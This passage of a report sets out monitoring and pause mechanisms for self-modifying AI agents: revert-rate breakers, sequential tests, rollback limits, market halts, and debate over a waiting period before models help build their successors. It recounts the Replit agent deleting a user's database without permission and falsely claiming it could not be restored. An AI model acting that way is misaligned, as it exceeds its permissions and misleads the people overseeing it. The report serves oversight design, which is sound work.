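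Google advises against the simpler method of alerting only after errors have persisted for a set time. Any recovery restarts the timer, just as any success resets a count of consecutive failures to zero. A service that fails completely for five minutes in every ten would therefore never set off an alert that requires ten minutes of continuous errors.

A breaker that counts reverts over a long window would work better if it also checked a short one. Suppose the airline's agent has seven reverts in a bad morning and someone then corrects the refund documents. One ordinary revert 20 changes later could bring the count to 8 in 40 and pause an agent that is working well. Also requiring, for example, at least two reverts in the last ten changes would prevent that.

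The published numbers can't be used directly. Google sets the short window at one-twelfth of the long one, which would be less than two changes for a window of 20. The burn rates don't fit either, because if 5% of changes normally fail, even total failure gives a burn rate of only 20, which could never reach a threshold of 36. The airline could combine the 8-of-40 rule with a rule that trips after four reverts in a row. At a 5% revert rate, four in a row happens by chance about once in 168,000 changes, or 11 years, so the extra rule adds almost no false trips. It also cuts the delay in a complete breakdown from eight changes to four.

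### Tests that stay valid at every check

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is reliable only if the operator looks at it once, at a time fixed beforehand. A breaker checks it after every change, so there are many chances for a false alarm. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It is a series of intervals, one after each observation, built so that there is at least a 95% chance that they all contain the true value, however long the series runs. Each interval is wider than an ordinary confidence interval. The operator can check as often as desired, and the breaker can trip as soon as the whole interval lies above the highest acceptable revert rate.

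A simple way to build a confidence sequence is with a betting game. A bettor starts with $1 and bets on each change, multiplying the money by 4 after a revert and by 0.84 after a surviving change. If the true revert rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.84 ≈ 1, so the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, a fair game has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever turning $1 into $1,000, and at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning it into $20. The 95% confidence sequence comes from running a similar game against every possible revert rate and keeping the rates whose games have never reached $20.

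These multipliers are the CUSUM scores before taking logarithms, but the game has no floor to limit losses. The game will probably never trip falsely, whereas CUSUM eventually will, however high its limit, but the game can be very slow to detect a fault. After 200 healthy changes, or five days, a typical gambler has lost so much that a new fault would take about 180 changes to bring the total to $1,000, compared with 49 from a fresh start. Smaller or mixed bets reduce this delay, as does restarting the game occasionally.

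*What Changed?* (2026), a study of methods for detecting shifts in data, reports that a betting test raised no false alarms but had a 20% longer delay. However, the test's guarantee on false alarms covers only the stretch between one reset and the next. A breaker that resets after every trip therefore needs to divide its total allowance for false alarms among all future stretches.

### Setting the limit from costs

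None of these methods determines how many false trips are acceptable. That depends on what a false trip costs, what an undetected fault costs, and how often faults occur. The average cost per change is approximately

*F*/*A* + *H* × *D*/*T*,

where *F* is the cost of a false trip, *A* the average number of changes between false trips, *H* the cost of an undetected fault per change, *D* the detection delay in changes, and *T* the average number of changes between faults. For CUSUM, the delay grows in proportion to the logarithm of *A*, and the total is lowest when

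*A* = 0.14 × *F* × *T*/*H*.

(The 0.14 is the average rise in the sum per change during the fault.)

Suppose a false trip costs the airline $2,000, mostly in engineers' time, and an undetected fault costs $100 an hour, or $60 per change. If a fault occurs every 60 days, or 2,400 changes, the best setting puts false trips about 11,200 changes apart. This corresponds to a CUSUM limit of about 6.4, slightly below ln 1,000. The same costs can rank the three window rules:

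| Rule | Cost per day if a false trip costs $2,000 | Cost per day if a false trip costs $50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of the last 10 | $1,090 | $38 |
| 4 of the last 20 | $190 | $27 |
| 8 of the last 40 | $54 | $47 |

The 4-of-20 rule makes sense if a timer soon restarts the agent and a false trip does little harm. If engineers have to investigate every pause, the longer window costs less than a third as much. An operator therefore needs to decide how a pause will end before choosing the window.

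*Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a tutorial, describes an older version of this calculation by the mathematician Albert Shiryaev, which minimises the expected delay plus a penalty for a false alarm, given a known chance at each step that the fault begins. The best rule is then to trip once the probability that the fault has already begun passes a fixed level. An operator who can't set a penalty for false trips could instead fix the delay they can tolerate and look for the rule with the fewest false alarms, as Mei (2006) does in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*.

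Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, show how much the answer depends on cost. They tested policies for keeping deployed prediction models up to date on 13 data streams, scoring each policy by the total cost of its errors, retraining, alerts and rollbacks. Their own policy put every retrained model through a canary trial and rolled it back if it failed. When retraining cost no more than a single wrong prediction, the policy did better on 11 of the 13 streams without the trial and its rollbacks. At higher costs, the full policy beat three simpler ones on four streams, but only within a limited range of costs on each. The study tested prediction models rather than self-modifying agents, so it supports doing the calculation more than any particular setting.

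### When changes are related to each other

The arithmetic so far assumes that each change succeeds or fails independently and that a healthy agent's revert rate stays the same. A self-modifying agent is likely to break both assumptions. Lonkar points out that the next proposal may depend on earlier successes and failures, and that a change can alter how the system produces later evidence, for example by changing the format of the answers the verifier scores.

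An agent that fails to fix a problem may try again with a similar edit, so its reverts can come in clusters. Suppose the airline's agent makes changes in pairs that succeed or fail together. The overall revert rate is still 5%, but now two bad pairs in ten are enough for four reverts. The chance of reaching four is 8.6%, more than five times the binomial figure of 1.6%. A changing revert rate has a similar effect. If the rate is 1% on half of all days and 9% on the others, the chance of reaching four reverts averages about 5%.

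Reusing the sample taken after one change as the baseline for the next also makes the two decisions dependent on each other. If that sample happens to contain easy conversations, the agent keeps the first change, and the second then has to match an inflated score.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, measured how badly shared data can damage a test meant to stay valid at every check. Their system adjusted a fixed model's forecasts as results came in, and they used a betting test to check the errors for signs of trouble. Each forecast covered 96 steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of the 96 outcomes used to score them. In a simulation with no fault, this overlap raised the number of runs with a false alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. On real data without injected faults, a standard version of the test raised an alarm in all 180 runs, although its guarantee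 allows about nine. Some of those alarms may reflect real shifts in the data, but spacing the forecasts so that they shared no outcomes removed most of them. The airline's equivalent is to use fresh conversations for every comparison.

Adaptation can also hide a fault. Han and colleagues found that their system adapted to a lasting change in the data within 96 steps. After that, its own errors showed little sign of the change, while the unadjusted model's errors stayed high. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) describes the same effect in classifiers that keep learning. A permanent change raises these classifiers' errors only briefly, so a window much longer than that rise dilutes it, and CUSUM may raise an alarm only after the system has begun to adapt. If the operator keeps an unmodified copy of the agent and scores it on the same tasks, the agent's edits can't hide the change in that copy's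 scores.

*The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) argues that updating the limit from recent data can hide slow faults, because the adjustment that keeps false alarms on target also adjusts to the faults. If the airline re-estimated its normal revert rate every week, a gradual rise from 5% to 10% would be treated as normal, and the rule would trip about as often as expected throughout.

A safer approach is to run the proposed rule over the agent's own logs from a period that engineers have checked and believe was healthy, keeping the changes in their original order to preserve any clusters. If the 4-of-20 rule trips six times in a month of such logs instead of the expected two or three, the operator has grounds to lengthen the window. For a rule that should trip once a year, the test needs many months of logs to be informative, and after a few thousand edits the agent may no longer resemble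 the one that produced them.

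## What undoing a change restores

A revert puts an earlier version of the agent back into service, but that doesn't always bring back the earlier behaviour, and it never takes back what the agent did in the meantime. Wang and Qi measure how recoverable a change is in three ways:

- **Re-approval** is 0 if the operator can write the old version straight back. It is 1 if the old version is gone, so that something has to produce a new undo and the verifier has to approve it.
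- **Restoration fidelity** is the share of a fixed set of test tasks that end the same way after the undo as they did before the change.
- **Blast radius** is the share of test tasks whose outcome differed while the change was live.

Re-approval matters because the new undo has to pass the same verifier that has just let a bad change through.

### A stored copy and a rewritten one

Wang and Qi measured all three on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer and edits a database of bookings. The agent's and customer's behavior varies slightly between runs, so Wang and Qi first ran the unchanged agent twice to measure the noise floor, the difference in outcomes that occurs without any change. On 20 test tasks, 95% of the outcomes matched. On the full set of 50 tasks, which they used to measure blast radius, 8% differed.

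Restoring a prompt from a stored copy also gave a 95% match, with a margin of error of about 4 points on the difference from the noise floor. This is expected, since the restored prompt is identical to the original. The researchers then hid the old prompt from the model that writes the agent's prompt revisions and asked it to undo the change. Its three attempts matched the original agent on 75%, 83% and 90% of tasks, compared with a noise floor of 98%. Overall, the attempts fell 16 points short of the noise floor.

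The comparison isn't quite even. The rewritten undos ran on the 30 training tasks rather than the test tasks, and they were so similar that they amount to one kind of undo tried three times. The verifier also rejected all three, so none would have gone live. If an operator has no stored copy, such a rejection leaves the faulty version in service until a person intervenes.

To measure blast radius, Wang and Qi deployed four approved prompt changes one at a time, but lost some of the data for one. The other three altered the outcomes of 24%, 28% and 24% of tasks, which is 17 points more than normal variation. Across the three, 20 outcomes went from success to failure and 18 went the other way, so the average success rate fell by only about one point. If 1,000 customers contacted the airline while such a change was live, about 170 of them would get a different result because of it, some better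 and some worse, and a later revert would not reach any of them. (That assumes that real customers resemble the benchmark's tasks.)

Wang and Qi's experiment covered only prompt edits. Their conclusions about tools, skills and weights follow from the definitions.

### What the operator has to save

| What the agent changes | What the operator must save | What can still go wrong after a revert |
|---|---|---|
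| Prompt | The full previous text | The old text may describe a policy that no longer applies |
| Tool definition | The previous description, and the version of the tool it describes | The outside service may no longer accept the old inputs |
| Memory | A snapshot, and a record of which entries came from which | Summaries and stored procedures may still contain the fault |
| Code | The previous build, its settings, and the steps for converting data back | The old code may be unable to read data that the new code wrote |
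| Weights | The previous checkpoint or adapter | Memories and cached answers from the changed model remain |

Prompts and tool descriptions are short texts, so keeping all 40 of a day's versions takes almost no storage. But the old text alone may not be enough to undo a change. Lonkar says a full recovery package may include tool and interface versions, feature flags, routing settings, and information on whether the old version can still read the agent's memory. He recommends that operators test the rollback procedure beforehand.

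Reverts of code need testing because they may not restore everything. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested the documented way to undo an agent's commit in Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code. In the ordinary case, it restored everything they measured. When the commit had completed a merge of two lines of work, the same command restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was in progress. Old code can also be dangerous itself. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital made matters worse by removing new code.

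Weights are easy to restore if the operator plans for it. Many operators train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that sits on top of an unchanged model, and can switch back to the previous adapter. Wang and Qi's platform works this way, so undoing even a weight update requires no re-approval. Weight updates on the platform need a person's approval because of doubts about the verifier, not because they are hard to undo. An operator who trains the only copy of a model in place has no earlier version to restore.

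The faulty version is also worth keeping. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends quarantining it and recording what came from it before deleting anything, because a hasty clean-up can destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

### When later changes build on the faulty one

Suppose that in change 12, the airline's agent correctly rewrites the refund tool's description to require a booking number, but mistakenly gives the refund window as 48 hours instead of 24. Few customers ask for a refund on the second day, so the score barely falls and the change stays in place. Change 13 stores a refund procedure that repeats the 48-hour figure. Change 14 saves a summary of recent cases based on it. Changes 15 to 18 adapt the prompt and other tools to the new booking-number format. Then a check of the accounts reveals the error.

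Undoing change 12 alone corrects the tool description, but the wrong figure remains in the procedure and the summary. Changes 15 to 18 may also stop working, because they rely on a format that isn't in the restored description. *Organon* (2026) describes a self-improving agent for scientific discovery that stores an undo with every component it activates. The undo is guaranteed to work only if all the other components stay as they were, and here six later changes have altered them.

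An undo can also remove the wrong change. When Waghmare and Sufi had a second contributor commit work after the agent, the usual command for undoing the latest commit removed the contributor's work from the branch and left the agent's commit in place. They also found that restoring a text file from the copy saved before the agent's edit erased everything written since. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current one, removed only the agent's edit when the later edit was in another paragraph. If both edits touched the same line, the program changed nothing and left the conflict for a person to resolve. A merge would not help with change 13, though, because the copied figure is in a different file and no lines overlap.

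Copies of this kind are common in agents' memories. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing memory systems by deleting, correcting or replacing source entries. Afterwards, between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected material was still available to the agent, and more than 92% of the agent's later actions relied on outdated information. The paper's own method withdraws everything derived from the faulty entry, rebuilds what it can, and returns only the items that pass a check. This removes all the affected material if the system has a complete record of what was derived from what, but much of that material is never restored. On one benchmark, the method restored between 22% and 45% of the items it classified as repairable, and even an exhaustive repair restored less than half.

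In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared narrow and broad repairs on 150 tasks in shopping, travel and customer support. They planted faulty memories, identified them for each repair method, and checked whether the agent then answered correctly. For the tasks it got right, they reran the last request with the repaired memory to see whether the failure returned.

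| Repair | Correct answer after the repair | Failure returned on the second run | Sound memories kept | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the memories the agent had retrieved | 34% | 43% | 79% | 4 |
| Erase the whole memory | 41% | 20% | 0% | 4 |
| Delete the fault, trace what depends on it, and redo the affected steps that the answer needs | 85% | 27% | 100% | 6 |
| The same, but redo every step | 84% | 7% | 100% | 24 |

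Erasing everything is certain to remove the fault, but the agent still failed most tasks, probably because it had also lost facts it needed. Tracing did much better, but more than a quarter of its successes didn't last, and making them last took four times as many model calls. The test provides less evidence about derived memories like the airline's summary. Tracing flagged 143 of these, but 141 counted as sound because they had at least one source outside the fault, even if that source supported only part of the memory. All the results come from one run per method.

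An operator could therefore respond to change 12 in three ways:

| What the operator undoes | What is lost | How surely the fault goes |
|---|---|---|
| Change 12 only | The booking-number requirement, and perhaps the working of changes 15 to 18 | Poorly: the wrong figure survives in 13 and 14 |
| Changes 12 to 18 | About four hours of changes, including the good ones | Well, if the fault really began at 12 and the saved versions are complete |
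| Everything since the last version known to work | Possibly days of changes | Best, as far as the tests reach |

The last option depends on what "known to work" means. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly optimize programs that check permissions before acting. Some of the optimized programs saved time by storing the answer to a permission check instead of asking again, and they passed every test. The researchers then changed the rules so that someone else could withdraw a permission without updating the program's stored answer. In 22 of 48 runs, the system kept choosing an unsafe program because it ranked versions by their old scores, although a correct version was available every time. When the stored versions were retested under the new rules, the system's choice passed the main tests in all 48 runs, but a separate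 set of tests found six of those choices unsafe.

Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend returning to an earlier version only if it passes the current tests. If none does, their system shuts the program down rather than just pausing changes to it. On the morning after the refund policy changes, the airline could easily have no version that passes, because every stored version follows the old policy. No revert can make the agent handle refunds correctly, so staff would have to take over refunds until someone updates the documents.

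The version a repair starts from also affects whether it succeeds. Zhang and colleagues had three models try to fix 42 failed programs by editing either the failed version or the original, correct one. After six rounds, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models edited the failed version, compared with one when they edited the original. Most of the difference came from one model. A real operator also may not have an original that is known to be correct.

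For the airline, undoing changes 12 to 18 seems the best default, as long as version 11 passes the current tests. The agent can then resubmit the later changes to the gate one at a time, after rewriting any that depended on the wrong figure. Undoing a single change is safe when it is the latest one, because nothing has been built on it yet. If a breaker acts before change 13 goes live, only change 12 has to be undone.

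### Messages, payments and deleted data

According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), a system can always roll back an agent's own context and beliefs, but it can only partly reverse the agent's effects on the outside world. For example, if an agent cancels a customer's seat, restoring the agent's earlier prompt doesn't give the seat back.

The usual partial remedy is a compensating action, which offsets an earlier one. Database designers formalized the idea in 1987 as the saga, which *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies to agents. A saga splits a long job into small steps and pairs each with an operation that undoes its effects, so the system can work backwards if a later step fails. *POLAR* (2026) describes two earlier versions for agents. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it plans the task, while STRATUS keeps a stack of the actions taken and has a separate agent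 reverse them. *RAC* objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the inputs for its compensating calls, and the model may invent them. An automatic revert that works this way has the same weakness as the rewritten prompts, because a model makes up the undo after the change.

Compensation also rarely restores the original situation. The airline can rebook a passenger whose flight the agent cancelled, but only if there are seats left. It can ask for a mistaken refund back, but the customer may refuse. It can correct a message, but the customer may already have read it and acted on it. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) limits compensation to harm whose cost people can bound in advance and measure afterwards. Leaks, irreversible transfers and physical effects fall outside that limit, so they need a strict gate or someone's approval.

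Deleted data is recoverable if a copy exists somewhere the agent can't reach. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's database without permission. According to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, the agent told him that restoring it was impossible, but Replit's checkpoints restored it. An agent's own account of what it can undo is therefore poor evidence. People also find it hard to judge what can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents use and marked 115 of them as irreversible. When one of them reviewed 148 labels with AI help, he agreed with only 75, and nearly all his corrections rated the tool's effects as harder to undo.

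A revert can even cause new harm outside the system. If it restores the agent's memory to a point before a refund went out, the agent may pay the refund again. *Always-On Agents* describes such duplicates as a known failure after restarts, and recommends linking every outside action to the records that justified it. If the airline keeps a log of these links where a revert can't overwrite it, it can avoid paying twice and list the customers who received a refund under the 48-hour rule.

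### Which changes need a gate

Wang and Qi's rule allows a change to go live without a person's approval only if the operator has kept the old version and has measured how well the verifier agrees with a trusted one. Their platform applies the rule by type of change, which seems too coarse for an agent that can spend money. Rewording a greeting and deleting "confirm before any cancellation" are both prompt edits that the operator can reverse in seconds. But after the second edit, the agent may cancel real bookings before the operator reverses it. Lonkar's risk tiers handle this better because they depend on what a change affects. The highest tier includes changes to financial workflows and to what the agent may do outside the system.

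An automatic revert is enough when the old version is stored, the damage would show in the score before much else builds on the change, and the agent's actions in the meantime are harmless or easy to compensate for. At the airline, that covers most changes to wording, to how the agent searches its documents, and to tools that only look things up. Switching to a new adapter could also qualify if the same limits apply to what the agent does with it, though the evidence on changes to weights is weaker.

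The gate has to stop bad changes that would let the agent pay, cancel, delete or send more than before, and those that would overwrite the only copy of a model or a memory or convert stored data irreversibly. Saving a copy first prevents the loss of models, memories and data, and delaying the agent's actions can reduce the harm from the actions themselves. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds back irreversible effects until it has checked the whole task. The airline could similarly hold refunds after each change to the refund instructions, but the hold would have to last at least until the revert rule had collected its sample. With a 5-point threshold and 1% false reverts, that would take about 690 conversations, and customers would be waiting for their money throughout.

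## What a pause stops, how long it lasts and how it ends

Holding refunds until enough conversations have come in is a small pause on one kind of action. For a pause on self-modification, the operator must choose the scope (which changes it stops), the length, and the reset (the event that lets changes start again). The airline's breaker pauses the agent after 4 reverts in 20 changes, but that rule doesn't specify any of the three.

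### Which changes to stop

The lightest pause only stops changes from going live. The agent can still draft changes and test them on stored conversations, and the gate's results show whether its drafts are still bad. The drawback is that after three days 120 drafts would be waiting, too many to release at once if the operator wants to trace a fall in the score to one of them.

Governments would face a similar problem if they limited the computing power AI companies may use for training. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that such a limit leads to rapid progress later only if progress can largely catch up to where it would have been without the limit, and either the limit ends suddenly or companies evade it. The airline can avoid a sudden ending by releasing the drafts at the usual forty a day or by throwing them away.

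A pause can also cover a single class of changes. When the refund policy went stale, all four reverts involved refund instructions, so the airline could have paused only those and let the agent go on improving its document searches. A broken verifier affects every class. Checking which classes the reverts come from helps distinguish the two cases. If the agent's changes divide evenly among four classes, four reverts with a general cause would all fall in one class only 1 time in 64. A reasonable rule is to pause one class if all the reverts come from it, and everything otherwise.

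Whatever its scope, the pause has to leave reverts and repairs by staff alone. Otherwise it would also block the fix.

### A timer, a trial or a latch

A timer restarts the agent after a fixed time, whether or not the fault is gone. This works well for faults that end by themselves, such as an overloaded outside service. But suppose the refund documents stay out of date, 20% of changes keep failing, and a timer restarts the agent after 12 hours with a cleared count. The 4-of-20 rule takes about 14 hours to trip at this failure rate, so the agent spends about 14 of every 26 hours, more than half its time, editing itself with a known fault. Doubling the pause after each repeat trip (12 hours, then 24, then 48) would cut that share to about 12% over the first month.

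A half-open breaker restarts the agent only if a few trial changes go well. A single successful call is good evidence that a dead server has recovered, but a faulty agent may still get four changes out of five right, so one success means little:

| Trial | Healthy agent passes (5% reverts) | Faulty agent passes (20% reverts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 change, no revert | 95% | 80% |
| 5 changes, no reverts | 77% | 33% |
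| 20 changes, at most 3 reverts | 98% | 41% |
| 20 changes, at most 1 revert | 74% | 7% |

The last trial is a good test, but it takes half a day and its changes are live, so any bad ones affect customers. The airline could limit the harm by showing the trial changes to only some customers, although the scores would then take longer to collect.

A latch keeps the pause in place until someone releases it, much as a tripped household circuit breaker stays off until someone resets it. This prevents an agent from restarting before anyone has looked at the fault, but it also makes every false trip last until somebody is available. With 2.5 false trips a month and an average of ten hours before each release, false trips stop the airline's improvements for 25 hours a month.

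The three resets work well together. Suppose the airline's breaker runs the strict trial after a trip, repeats it if the agent fails, and latches after a second failure. A healthy agent fails both trials only 7% of the time, so a false trip would reach a person about once in six months. An agent with the 20% fault would be latched 87% of the time. Otherwise it would restart, and the breaker would have to trip again to stop it.

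### Why restarting should be harder than staying on

In the table's third row, the agent restarts if it has fewer than four reverts in twenty changes, the same standard it must meet to avoid a trip. Four in ten faulty agents would pass. That standard is adequate for an agent with no history of trouble, but a trip is evidence of a fault.

With the figures used earlier to choose a window, a fault begins about once every 2,400 changes, and the 4-of-20 rule trips falsely about once every 480. About one trip in six (17%) is therefore caused by a real fault. At an ordinary moment, the chance that the agent has an undetected fault is about 1%. If the fault doesn't go away by itself, the chance that the agent is still faulty after a pause falls to about 8% if it passes the lenient trial and about 2% if it passes the strict one.

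A breaker with one limit for both stopping and starting can also switch back and forth indefinitely. Suppose the airline pauses changes when the agent solves fewer than 75% of an hour's 500 conversations, and lifts the pause when it solves 75% or more. If the agent's true rate falls to 75%, each hourly result is about equally likely to land on either side of the limit. The pause would switch on or off about 12 times a day, even though the agent's performance hadn't changed.

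If the pause ends only at 80%, the agent's normal rate, an agent stuck at 75% would reach that by luck about once in 200 hours, while one that had recovered would reach it in about two hours on average. Engineers call a gap between the thresholds for starting and stopping something hysteresis. For example, a thermostat may turn the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C so that the boiler doesn't fire every few seconds.

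### Market-wide halts

Stock markets have the best-documented pauses. US exchanges stop all trading in shares when the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls far enough below its previous day's close:

| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. to the 4 p.m. close |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Closed for the day | Closed for the day |

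The 7% and 13% limits can each halt the market only once a day, so an index that reopens 7% down and hovers there can't trigger another halt unless its loss for the day reaches 13%. (China's short-lived breaker of 2016 had limits only two percentage points apart.) A timer ends the halt after 15 minutes. This gives buyers time to arrive, because traders can enter and cancel orders during the halt, and trading in each share resumes with an auction that matches the accumulated orders at a single price.

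The 7% limit tripped four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread:

| Date | Time of the halt | Index at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

On three of the four days, the index closed below its level when trading halted. That isn't strong evidence against the halts, because the bad news was real and a pause couldn't change it. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended, but nobody can know how those days would have gone without them.

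### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the afternoon's events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (S&P 500 futures) worth about $4.1 billion. Its selling program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. From 2:41, the price fell about 3% in four minutes.

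At 2:45:28, an automatic check called Stop Logic stopped trading in the E-Mini at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange for five seconds. Stop Logic trips when the next trades would set off a chain of waiting sell orders and push the price beyond a set range. During the five seconds, selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

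The SEC-CFTC report treats the pause as the turning point, and the timing makes that plausible, but this is one event with no comparison. The pause didn't remove the original cause, since the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while the market was rising. It seems to have worked by giving buyers a moment to return. A self-modifying agent wouldn't get that benefit, because five seconds without edits wouldn't help if its reference documents were wrong.

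The pause also covered only the E-Mini. Many trading firms' own systems had stopped automatically when prices moved sharply. Each firm had good reason to stop, but together they left individual shares with almost no buyers. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from those of minutes earlier. The exchanges and the industry's regulator later cancelled these trades, which amounts to a revert.

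The market-wide breaker never tripped. Its lowest limit then was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which was down about 9.2% at its worst. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because that limit no longer triggered a halt after 2:30 p.m. The reforms that followed introduced the current 7% limit. A check on the next few trades in one contract had acted within seconds, while the broad index was still short of its limit. The airline's equivalent would be to count reverts for refund instructions separately, as well as for the agent as a whole.

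### A pause that needs no trigger

Unlike the pauses described so far, a fixed waiting period doesn't depend on a measurement that could be wrong or late, because it applies to every new version, good or bad.

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a pause for AI models that help to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on that process. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the law would bar companies from using a new frontier model to improve later ones for the first 60 to 90 days. An agency could extend the period substantially.

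Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day pause. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait that long before using the model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt, and the company's voluntary steps are experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

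The effect of a wait depends on how fast the loop already runs. Suppose a model needs 120 days to produce its successor, each new model needs half as long as the one before, and no work on the next model happens during the wait:

| Successor | Days with no wait | Days with a 14-day wait | Days with a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 134 | 180 |
| 2 | 60 | 74 | 120 |
| 3 | 30 | 44 | 90 |
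| 4 | 15 | 29 | 75 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 21.5 | 67.5 |
| 6 | 3.75 | 17.75 | 63.75 |
| Total | 236 | 320 | 596 |

The 14-day wait adds 12% to the first step but makes the sixth almost five times as long. Without a wait, if the steps kept shrinking at the same rate, any number of later generations would fit into the four days after the sixth. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a 60-day wait at most six. The rule slows a runaway loop most when the loop is fastest, even if nobody notices that it is running away.

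A 14-day wait delays the research by less than 14 days, because the older model keeps working. When the first successor appears, its predecessor can do about 12% of the next job during the wait, so that job takes 67 days instead of the 74 it would take if work stopped. Later, an older model might be fast enough to finish a successor within the wait. The rule therefore limits how often a gain can feed back into the research, but not the size of the gain. Researchers can also spend the two weeks preparing experiments for the new model to start on day 15.

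Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

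These are medians of wide ranges. The figures for the longer period generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. In the model, another step by Anthropic, a one-time six-week delay in pretraining its next AI model, has an effect of only two or three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. A recurring rule can evidently slow progress more than a longer one-time delay that leaves other research running.

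The assumption about small improvements matters because someone still has to decide what a waiting period covers, even though no one has to detect a fault. Amodei's proposed law covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that released many modest upgrades might never trigger the waiting period, much as small losses can stay below a revert threshold. The exemption for safety work has a similar problem. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic is improving its training environments and pretraining data to align its models better. Such work could easily make the next model more capable too.

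A waiting period also delays work when nothing is wrong. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues prefer a trigger. They want governments to define in advance the level at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and to push companies to move resources away from the riskiest work only once the companies pass that level. This avoids needless delay but depends on measuring the level in time. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* takes a middle position. Because nobody can time a full pause precisely, it favours limits of adjustable strength, such as caps that rise at a controlled rate. Amodei's waiting period is adjustable in this sense, since the agency could lengthen it.

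### Is 14 days too short?

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day rule hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of models would pass before Anthropic lost the ability to stop them. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, so the rule would postpone catastrophe by less than three months. Häggström calls even this optimistic, because it assumes that nothing else progresses during the waits and that six generations are needed. Lifland's estimates, which measure the delay to different milestones, are shorter.

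Amodei's essay appeared two days before this criticism, so it doesn't answer Häggström directly. Amodei argues that even a short wait prevents a new model from starting on the next generation immediately. He presents the 14 days as a small first step that Anthropic may lengthen, and he wants the law to require much more. By Häggström's arithmetic, waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months over six generations.

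Amodei and Häggström disagree mainly over whether to stop altogether. Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Häggström replies that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delay, even if its competitors do not.

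The proposal has another weakness, which doesn't depend on guesses as Häggström's figures do. It allows time for tests but doesn't require the new model to pass them. The waiting period ends after a fixed time, so on day 15 Anthropic may use the model for capability research whatever the previous two weeks have shown. Amodei's other principles would partly fill this gap with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block the training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. If the wait ended only when such tests were complete, it would work more like the strict trial described above.

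### What if rivals don't wait?

A law in one country doesn't bind companies elsewhere. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) made this objection to Amodei's first essay on the subject, in September. President Trump has also cited the risk of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

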